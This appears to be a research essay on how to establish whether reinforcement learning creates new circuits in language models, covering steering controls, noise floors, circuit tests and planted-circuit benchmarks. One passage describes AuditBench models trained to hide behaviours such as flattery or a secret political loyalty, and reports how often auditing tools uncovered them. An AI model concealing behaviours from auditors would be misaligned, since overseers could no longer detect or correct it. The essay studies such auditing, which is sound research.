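| What the researchers changed | Gap recovered, 1.5B and 32B pairs |
|---|---|
| Chose the category at random | 20% to 28% |
| Replaced the vectors with random ones of equal length | −28% and −13% |
| Randomised both the vectors and the categories | −8% and −1% |
| Steered at random positions | −8% and 28% |

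These results show that the trained vectors matter, and that it matters which one the system applies and where. They rule out the possibility that any disturbance of the right size would help. But vectors that added a computation would also have passed these controls, because random replacements would not add it.

The poor results for imitation-trained models are better evidence on this point. If training could make the vectors add whatever was missing, it should have closed more of those gaps too. These results show that the method has limits, but not that the base model already had everything the vectors can produce. A more direct control would train vectors the same way for a skill the base model certainly lacks, such as using a made-up notation, and measure how much of that skill they could supply.

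The small number of steered tokens doesn't rule out that steering dictates correct answers, though Venhoff and colleagues also argue that a few vectors on a few tokens can't contain enough information to do so. The hybrid steers where the two models disagree, and those are the most informative places. Replacing the base model's token with the thinking model's first choice at every disagreement would reproduce the thinking model's answer completely, however rare the disagreements were. If a system steers 50 of 1,000 tokens and has 15 vectors, its choices of where to steer and which vector to use could in principle convey nearly 480 bits, whereas specifying a whole number below 10,000 takes about 13. The base model probably can't decode most of this information.

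### The rule for when to act

The hybrid also depends on two components that the base model doesn't have. One is the thinking model, which reads every token and supplies the activations for choosing a category. If RL had built a new mismatch detector in the arithmetic example, that detector would help determine when to check a sum. The thinking model would use it to recognise the error, the SAE would pick a category for checking, and the base model would write "Wait". The hybrid would perform well, and the researchers would correctly count this as RL teaching "when", even though the detector was new.

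The other component is the network that sets the strength of each vector. It has 512 intermediate units and reads the base model's activation, so it could learn its own detector. Venhoff and colleagues reply that it only determines how strongly to steer, since the SAE has already chosen the category, but a strength near zero amounts to not steering. The strength varied widely for the 32B RL pair on GSM8K (mean 11.3, standard deviation 8.5), although some of this variation may be between categories. None of the four controls fixed the strength while keeping the trained vectors and the chosen categories. That test would show how much of the recovery depends on this network.

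Researchers can also check whether the base model ever uses a direction on its own. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) describes how patching along a direction can change a model's output through a normally dormant pathway, and suggests measuring how much ordinary activations vary along the relevant parts of that direction. If the base model's activations rarely moved along a trained vector, even when the model checked its work unprompted, the vector would more likely have added a behaviour than found an existing one.

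A simpler precaution is to take the vector from the base model's activations instead of training it to have an effect. *Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models* (2025) did this for backtracking. A vector from the base model induced backtracking in the fine-tuned reasoning model about as well as the reasoning model's own vector did, but neither vector made the base model backtrack. The base model apparently had the representation but did not use it to start backtracking, which fits recombination better than reuse. If the researchers had instead trained a vector until the base model backtracked, they might have concluded that the base model already had the whole mechanism.

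## What evidence would justify a confident claim?

The statement "RL built a new circuit for checking sums" contains at least five claims, and a study can establish some of them without the rest. The table lists them from weakest to strongest for the arithmetic example, in which a model starts to write "Wait" after a wrong total.

| Claim | Test | Result that would refute it | Common false inference |
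|---|---|---|---|
| The behaviour changed | Sample both checkpoints many times on the same new prompts | The checkpoints differ no more than two batches of samples from one checkpoint | A new habit in the text needs a new mechanism |
| The change has a location | Compare or swap parts of the two checkpoints, layer by layer | Randomly chosen layers differ, or transfer the behaviour, just as much | The part that changed most matters most |
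| That location causes the behaviour | Patch it in both directions, and patch random parts for comparison | Random parts have the same effect | A patch that moves the answer contains the step that produced it |
| The mechanism was absent before | Search the earlier checkpoint on many kinds of prompt, using a tool of known sensitivity | The earlier model computes the same thing on some prompt | The tool found nothing, so nothing was there |
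| RL produced the mechanism | Train copies of one checkpoint with RL and with other methods | A copy trained without the RL reward acquires it too | The base model lacks it and the finished model has it, so RL made it |

Nagar and Tan's tic-tac-toe experiments show that a feature can change a lot without determining the move. Prakash and colleagues' patch may have worked only because it copied heads whose output largely contained the answer.

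A claim that a mechanism was absent rests on failing to find it, whereas the other claims rest on something researchers can observe. One counterexample is enough to refute a claim of absence. If the base model compares stated and correct totals only when given a teacher's comments on homework, the detector existed before reinforcement learning, even if a thousand competition problems never activate it. Researchers therefore have to search the earlier model thoroughly, with probes, patches and prompts from unrelated settings. They also have to decide beforehand how specifically to describe the mechanism's function.

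### Controls

The easiest control is to run the tool several times on one checkpoint. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (2026) distinguishes between variation caused by drawing new prompts of the same kind and variation caused by rephrasing them. A better search method substantially reduced the first kind, but rephrasing remained a problem because differently worded prompts tend to activate different circuits. A study that gives the base model plain text and the RL model chat-formatted prompts could therefore find two different circuits even if training had changed neither.

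*Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) shows how to turn repeated measurements into a noise floor. It measures a circuit's faithfulness on a scale that runs from an empty circuit to the full model. The researchers drew two random samples, with repeats allowed, from the same 200 test prompts and recorded the difference between the same circuit's scores on each. They did this 2,000 times and set the noise floor at the difference that only 5% of the pairs exceeded. The median floor was 5.6 percentage points, so a smaller gap between two circuits could easily come from the choice of prompts. In one case the floor was about 122 points, because the scaling divides by the gap between the full model's score and the empty circuit's, which was nearly zero. The fraction M from the attention-swap study has the same weakness when two checkpoints behave almost alike.

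That floor covers only the scoring of a fixed circuit. A comparison across RL also needs repeated RL runs, because the model trains on answers it samples itself, and these vary with the random seed. A head that joins the circuit in only one run out of five is a poor basis for a claim about RL. In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) retrained models with three different orderings of the same data and found that their tools' scores barely changed. This is mildly reassuring, but none of the training was RL, and the tools were generally poor at detecting the behaviour they chose.

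To separate the effect of RL from that of its data, researchers can train another copy of the starting checkpoint by SFT on correct answers that the RL run produced. If this copy develops the same mismatch detector, the answers were enough to create it, and RL's contribution was finding them. The two copies should also show the behaviour equally often, because a stronger tendency is easier to detect. Szablewski and colleagues nearly matched the frequencies in their models by adjusting the learning rate and the amount of data.

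A control run with random rewards keeps the prompts, the sampling and the number of updates the same, but removes the information about which answers are right. Random rewards alone can raise test scores, so a change that appears in both the control run and the run with real rewards may improve scores without being related to learning to solve the problems.

Researchers also need to choose components on one set of prompts and test them on another, and it is easy to get this slightly wrong. Gupta and colleagues, who studied how models follow hints, added a single direction to a base model's activations to make it choose the hinted option. It chose that option on 87% of 120 prompts that they had not used to compute the direction, compared with 78% for the SFT model. But 45 of the 120 shared their question with a prompt that they had used. The overlap, which they disclose, probably can't explain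 an effect this large, but new questions would have removed the doubt.

Circuit studies also offer many choices of layer, cutoff and measure, and setting rules in advance guards against making those choices to fit the results. The same study set a threshold beforehand for how clearly attention to the hinted option had to rise during RL. OLMo met the threshold but Tulu did not. Without it, the study could easily have reported a rise in both models.

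### A noise floor with invented numbers

Suppose a researcher finds the circuit for checking sums before and after RL, and the two circuits share 60% of their connections. All the numbers in this example are invented. Taken alone, 60% looks like a large change. The researcher then searches the earlier checkpoint repeatedly, with new samples of prompts, and computes

excess change = overlap between two runs on one checkpoint − overlap between the two checkpoints

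If two runs on the same checkpoint typically share 62%, the excess is only 2 points. The comparison then can't show whether RL changed the circuit, because an unchanged model would have given almost the same result and a tool this noisy could miss a substantial change.

If two searches on one checkpoint find circuits that overlap by 90%, with a standard deviation of 2 points, the overlap between checkpoints is lower by 30 points, or fifteen standard deviations. This is a real difference between the checkpoints if repeated searches on the RL checkpoint agree about as well. If those searches overlap by only 65%, the search may have become noisier after RL, for instance because more connections have strengths close to the cutoff. The researcher would also want to compare several RL training runs. If circuits from two of them overlap by only 60%, much of the difference is specific to a training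 run.

Current tools are often closer to the first case. Méloux and colleagues found an average overlap of 0.561 between circuits when they resampled prompts. They also found that circuits varied more in Llama-3.2-1B than in the much smaller GPT-2. Instruction tuning made little difference to this variation, but they did not compare checkpoints from before and after RL.

Even the 30-point difference would not show that the RL model computes anything new. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Bayat Makou, Niu et al., 2026) extracted 75 circuits from five Pythia models for a simple copying task. The model sees a sequence such as A B C D, then some unrelated words, then A B C, and has to continue with D. The task stayed the same, but some prompts used common words and others used rare ones. The search method removed a connection if doing so changed the model's predictions by less than a set amount.

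Bayat Makou and colleagues found different circuits for common and rare words, with larger ones for rare words. To test whether the circuits also worked differently, they ran each one on the other kinds of word. Connections found in only one kind's circuit helped with the others too. In the four larger models, a core of connections shared by most of the circuits recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance. They call this apparent difference between circuits phantom specialization, and suggest that the search for circuits picks one of many interchangeable sets of connections.

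A result like this could also come from a test that can't detect differences, so the researchers built a case where the difference was real. They trained small transformers to copy from the prompt after one cue and to answer from memory after another, then switched off components to confirm that the two rules relied on different ones. When they ran the original test on these transformers, it found circuits that differed in both structure and function. For the copying task, they estimate that the test would usually have detected an advantage of 1.3 to 2.6 percentage points on a circuit's own kind of word, depending on the model. It would not have detected specialisation in individual features or token positions.

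The same transfer test could distinguish circuits that existed before RL from ones that formed during it. Researchers would keep only the earlier circuit's connections intact in the RL model and replace the signals on all the others. If the model still checked sums almost as well, the connections that appeared during RL would be unnecessary for that behaviour. If it stopped checking, at least some of those connections would matter, though they could be new links between old parts.

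Tests of a circuit would need to keep only the specific connections in it. A common shortcut is to keep everything a selected component sends out, which in the copying study made circuits look up to 85 percentage points more accurate than they were. Much of the research on RL counts attention heads, so it also works at the level of whole components rather than connections.

### Formal tests of a circuit

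Before comparing two circuits, it is worth checking whether each is a good description of its own model. Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, developed three strict statistical tests:

- Equivalence: on a random prompt, the circuit and the full model are about equally likely to do better than the other.
- Independence: once the circuit is removed, how well the rest of the model does on a prompt is unrelated to how well the full model does.
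- Minimality: removing any connection matters more than removing one from a random path that the researchers added to the circuit.

The tests covered six well-known circuits. Two were in transformers compiled from code, so the true circuit was known. Researchers had discovered the other four in trained models.

| Circuit | Equivalence | Independence | Minimality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two circuits compiled from code | pass | pass | pass |
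| Continuing a repeated sequence | fail | pass | pass |
| Naming the next variable in Python documentation | fail | fail | pass |
| Working out which person received something | fail | fail | fail |
| Naming a later year | fail | fail | fail |

The circuits that failed were not arbitrary. In an easier test, the last two in the table reproduced the model's behaviour better than random circuits 90% as large as the whole model. But the researchers could remove about half of the connections in the later-year circuit without making it less faithful. If researchers compared a circuit like that before and after RL, many of the connections that appeared or disappeared might not be necessary for the behaviour.

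A wrong circuit can also pass a test because the test used too few prompts. In the equivalence and independence tests, the starting assumption is that the circuit is right, and it passes unless the data contradict this. Shi and colleagues did not study how often a wrong circuit would pass. Suppose a circuit does better than the full model on 70% of prompts, while the test tolerates anything from 40% to 60%. At the usual 5% significance level, the circuit would wrongly pass about 89% of the time with 20 prompts and about 10% of the time with 200. A researcher who uses such a test to argue that the old circuit still explains the RL model should therefore report how large a departure the test could have detected.

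### Models with known answers

Formal tests check a circuit against the model's behaviour, and several circuits can pass. To find out whether a tool recovers the right one, researchers need models whose circuits they already know. Compiled transformers are an unrealistic test because most of their weights are zero. Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024), in *InterpBench*, instead trained 86 small transformers to contain known circuits. For each one, they started with a simple algorithm and assigned its steps to particular heads and MLP layers. Training then combined three objectives:

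- The transformer gives the right answer.
- If an assigned component receives its activation from a run on another input, the answer changes exactly as it would in the algorithm.
- If any other component receives such an activation, the answer stays the same.

The last objective is an addition to an earlier method. Without it, a network can get every answer right and pass every swap test on the assigned components even though other components also affect the answer.

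They compared five circuit-finding methods on 16 of these models. A slow method that tests each connection by intervention did best, but attribution patching with integrated gradients was statistically indistinguishable from it. Plain attribution patching, which several of the studies of RL relied on, did poorly. But the models are tiny, with one algorithm each, and some components outside the planted circuits affected the answer when the researchers set their outputs to zero. Passing this test therefore doesn't show that a tool will work on a large model, although a tool that fails it probably won't.

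Auditing benchmarks use much larger models, but they test whether an investigator can identify a hidden behaviour. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) gave each of 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B a hidden behaviour, such as flattery or a secret political loyalty, and trained them not to admit it. An AI investigator then questioned each model, with or without an extra tool, and made ten guesses about its hidden behaviour.

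The investigator succeeded 35.5% of the time with ordinary conversation alone. Its best tool, which used another model to generate many varied openings for the target to complete, raised this to 58.0%. Tools that read or changed activations helped with some of the easier models, where average success rose from 40.2% to 46.9%. SAEs gave little benefit on any type of model. Since the investigator only has to name the behaviour, even a perfect score would support only the weakest of the five claims. It would not show that a tool had found the responsible circuit, nor would it show when that circuit appeared.

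Scores on such benchmarks also depend heavily on how researchers planted the behaviour. Szablewski and colleagues used seven training methods to give small OLMo and Gemma models the same three habits, such as preferring Italian food. The habits were about equally strong, but the tools found them much more easily in some models than in others. Activation oracles, which answer questions about a model's activations, identified the habit 41.1% of the time on average in the directly trained models. The figure was 10.8% when the researchers had worked the habit into the model's normal DPO stage, and 16.3% in models that had learned it by imitating a trained model of another family.

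They also found that mixing an equal amount of unrelated data into the training data did not reliably prevent activation oracles from detecting a habit. It lowered the oracles' success substantially in two of eight comparisons, raised it in two and made little difference in four. This complicates the finding in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* that such mixing weakens the traces of training. A researcher therefore can't make a test model realistic just by adding unrelated data.

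### What a planted RL circuit would add

None of these benchmarks contains a circuit built by RL. InterpBench used supervised training, and the auditing models learned from examples, documents or preferences. Szablewski and colleagues warn that behaviours planted by RLVR may leave different kinds of traces. So there is still no detection rate for circuits built by RL, the kind in dispute.

To measure a tool's error rate, researchers could train small models from scratch on generated data and plant known parts in them before RL. One model would have a mismatch detector connected to a restart component, another would have both parts without the connection, and a third would have no detector. RL would then teach all three to check their sums equally often. Other researchers, who didn't know which model was which, would use the tool to classify what RL did in each as reuse, recombination or a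 new mechanism. With enough such models, the error rate could be split into how often researchers using the tool miss a new circuit and how often they mistake a strengthened old one for a new one.

RL may not produce the mechanism the design requires. The third model might learn to recheck every sum and never develop a detector. Researchers could add InterpBench's objectives to the reward to force the detector into chosen components, but then the objective would specify the mechanism, which ordinary RL does not do. They could instead use ordinary RL and then determine what the model learned through exhaustive interventions, which are possible only in very small models. The second option seems better because the goal is to learn what circuits made by RL look like.

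The planted models would also have to be reasonably normal apart from the planted behaviour. Otherwise, a tool might detect a clumsily planted circuit only because the training had disturbed the rest of the model. Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to train your model organism*, propose checking that a test model has the intended behaviour, keeps its general abilities, and still has natural-looking reasoning and activations. Among their models of bias in clinical reasoning, those trained with DPO stayed closer to the base model than those trained with SFT.

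### Which checkpoints are public?

Outsiders can already run many of these tests on small and medium-sized models. Tulu-3 has public checkpoints from its SFT, DPO and RLVR stages, and OLMo-2 has public DPO checkpoints and the final models trained from them with RL. OLMo-2 is more useful for showing that a mechanism was absent before RL, because its training data are also public, unlike those of the Llama model that Tulu-3 was built on. If a researcher claims that OLMo-2's base model never learned to check sums, others can search its pre-training text for examples of checking, such as corrected homework.

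Only one RL run is public at each size, so researchers who want to measure the variation between runs have to repeat the training themselves. Szablewski and colleagues reproduced the DPO stage of a one-billion-parameter OLMo model. Repeating RL should be affordable at that size too, but it would be much harder at 70 billion parameters.

Outsiders usually don't have the weights of even the finished version of a frontier model, so they can't examine its activations. They also lack the checkpoints from before RL, the training problems and graders, and the means to repeat a run. The lack of an earlier checkpoint is especially limiting because the strongest results in *The Model Organism Lottery* generally came from comparing a model with a reference. Szablewski and colleagues point out that many frontier models have no natural reference. When Anthropic compares snapshots of Claude, outsiders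 can assess Anthropic's reasoning but can't repeat the measurement.

### Is this standard too high?

A practitioner could reasonably object that almost no interpretability result would meet these requirements. Two of the field's best-known circuits failed all three of Shi and colleagues' strict tests. The controls also require a lot of compute. Bayat Makou and colleagues needed about 736 GPU-hours to extract their 75 circuits from models no larger than 1.4 billion parameters. At that rate, 100 searches on each of ten checkpoints would take nearly 10,000 GPU-hours, not counting the RL runs.

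The objection also draws on a common view that interpretability is for practical goals. Sharkey and colleagues define understanding a network's decisions as being able to use knowledge of its mechanisms to predict its behaviour or achieve some other practical goal. AuditBench also judges tools by whether they help an investigator succeed. Someone who wants to detect reward hacking can test a monitor on new examples of it. If the monitor works, it hardly matters whether RL created the feature the monitor uses.

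The best reply is that the standard should depend on the decision. Suppose acting on a claim gains b if the claim is true and loses c if it is false. Acting is worthwhile on average when

probability that the claim is true > c ÷ (b + c)

For example, adding a monitor to a layer might gain 4 if that layer drives the behaviour and lose 1 if it doesn't. Adding it is justified if the probability that the layer drives the behaviour is above 20%, and a single patching experiment with random controls might be enough evidence for that. A developer might instead want to skip a set of safety tests after RL, on the grounds that RL built nothing new and the earlier checkpoint passed them. If skipping the tests gains 1 when that reasoning is right and loses 99 when it is wrong, the developer needs to be more than 99% sure. A null result from a tool that misses most new circuits barely raises confidence,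 as the earlier arithmetic showed, so it could not justify skipping the tests.

The numbers are invented, and real ones would be hard to estimate, but the difference between the two decisions is large enough that rough estimates would still show it. Researchers can adjust the strictness of Shi and colleagues' easier tests by choosing the size of the random circuits and the share of them a candidate has to beat. A lenient standard causes trouble mainly when people reuse the result. A finding that was good enough for placing a monitor may later appear in an argument that RL is safe, which needs much stronger evidence.

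### Testing the claim that RL only elicits

The claim that RL only elicits what the base model already has needs the same five kinds of evidence. Its supporters can start by showing that the base model sometimes checks its sums, but it may use a different method from the RL model. They then have to locate the circuit the base model uses and show by patching that the same circuit drives checking after RL. If the RL model still checks sums with that circuit switched off, either RL built another circuit or the base model already had a second one, and they would have to find out which.

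Researchers also have to show that the mechanism existed before RL, and failing to find a new one is not enough. They would need to identify the detector in the base model, show that it distinguishes right totals from wrong ones in many wordings, and show that its output already affects the probability of "Wait". If the detector exists but doesn't affect that probability, RL made a new connection, and whether that still counts as elicitation depends on the definition. Successful steering would not show that the mechanism was already there, because a trained vector can add a computation. To trace the mechanism to pre-training, researchers would have to find it in the base model, not just in the DPO checkpoint.

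The word "only" adds a further requirement. A claim that RL built a new circuit needs one good example, while a claim that RL only elicits has to account for everything RL changed. For a single behaviour, researchers can at least measure how much they have explained:

share explained = improvement that disappears without the strengthened old circuit ÷ total improvement from RL

Researchers would return the circuit to its strength before RL and leave the rest of the RL model unchanged. Suppose, with invented numbers, that RL raises the rate of corrected sums from 10% to 60%, and that weakening the circuit in this way lowers the rate to 20%. If weakening random components of the same size has almost no effect, the circuit's added strength accounts for 40 of the 50 points, or 80%. That would be good evidence that RL mainly strengthened an old circuit for this behaviour. It would not prove that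 RL did only that, because the other 10 points could come from smaller changes to old circuits, from new connections or from a new mechanism.
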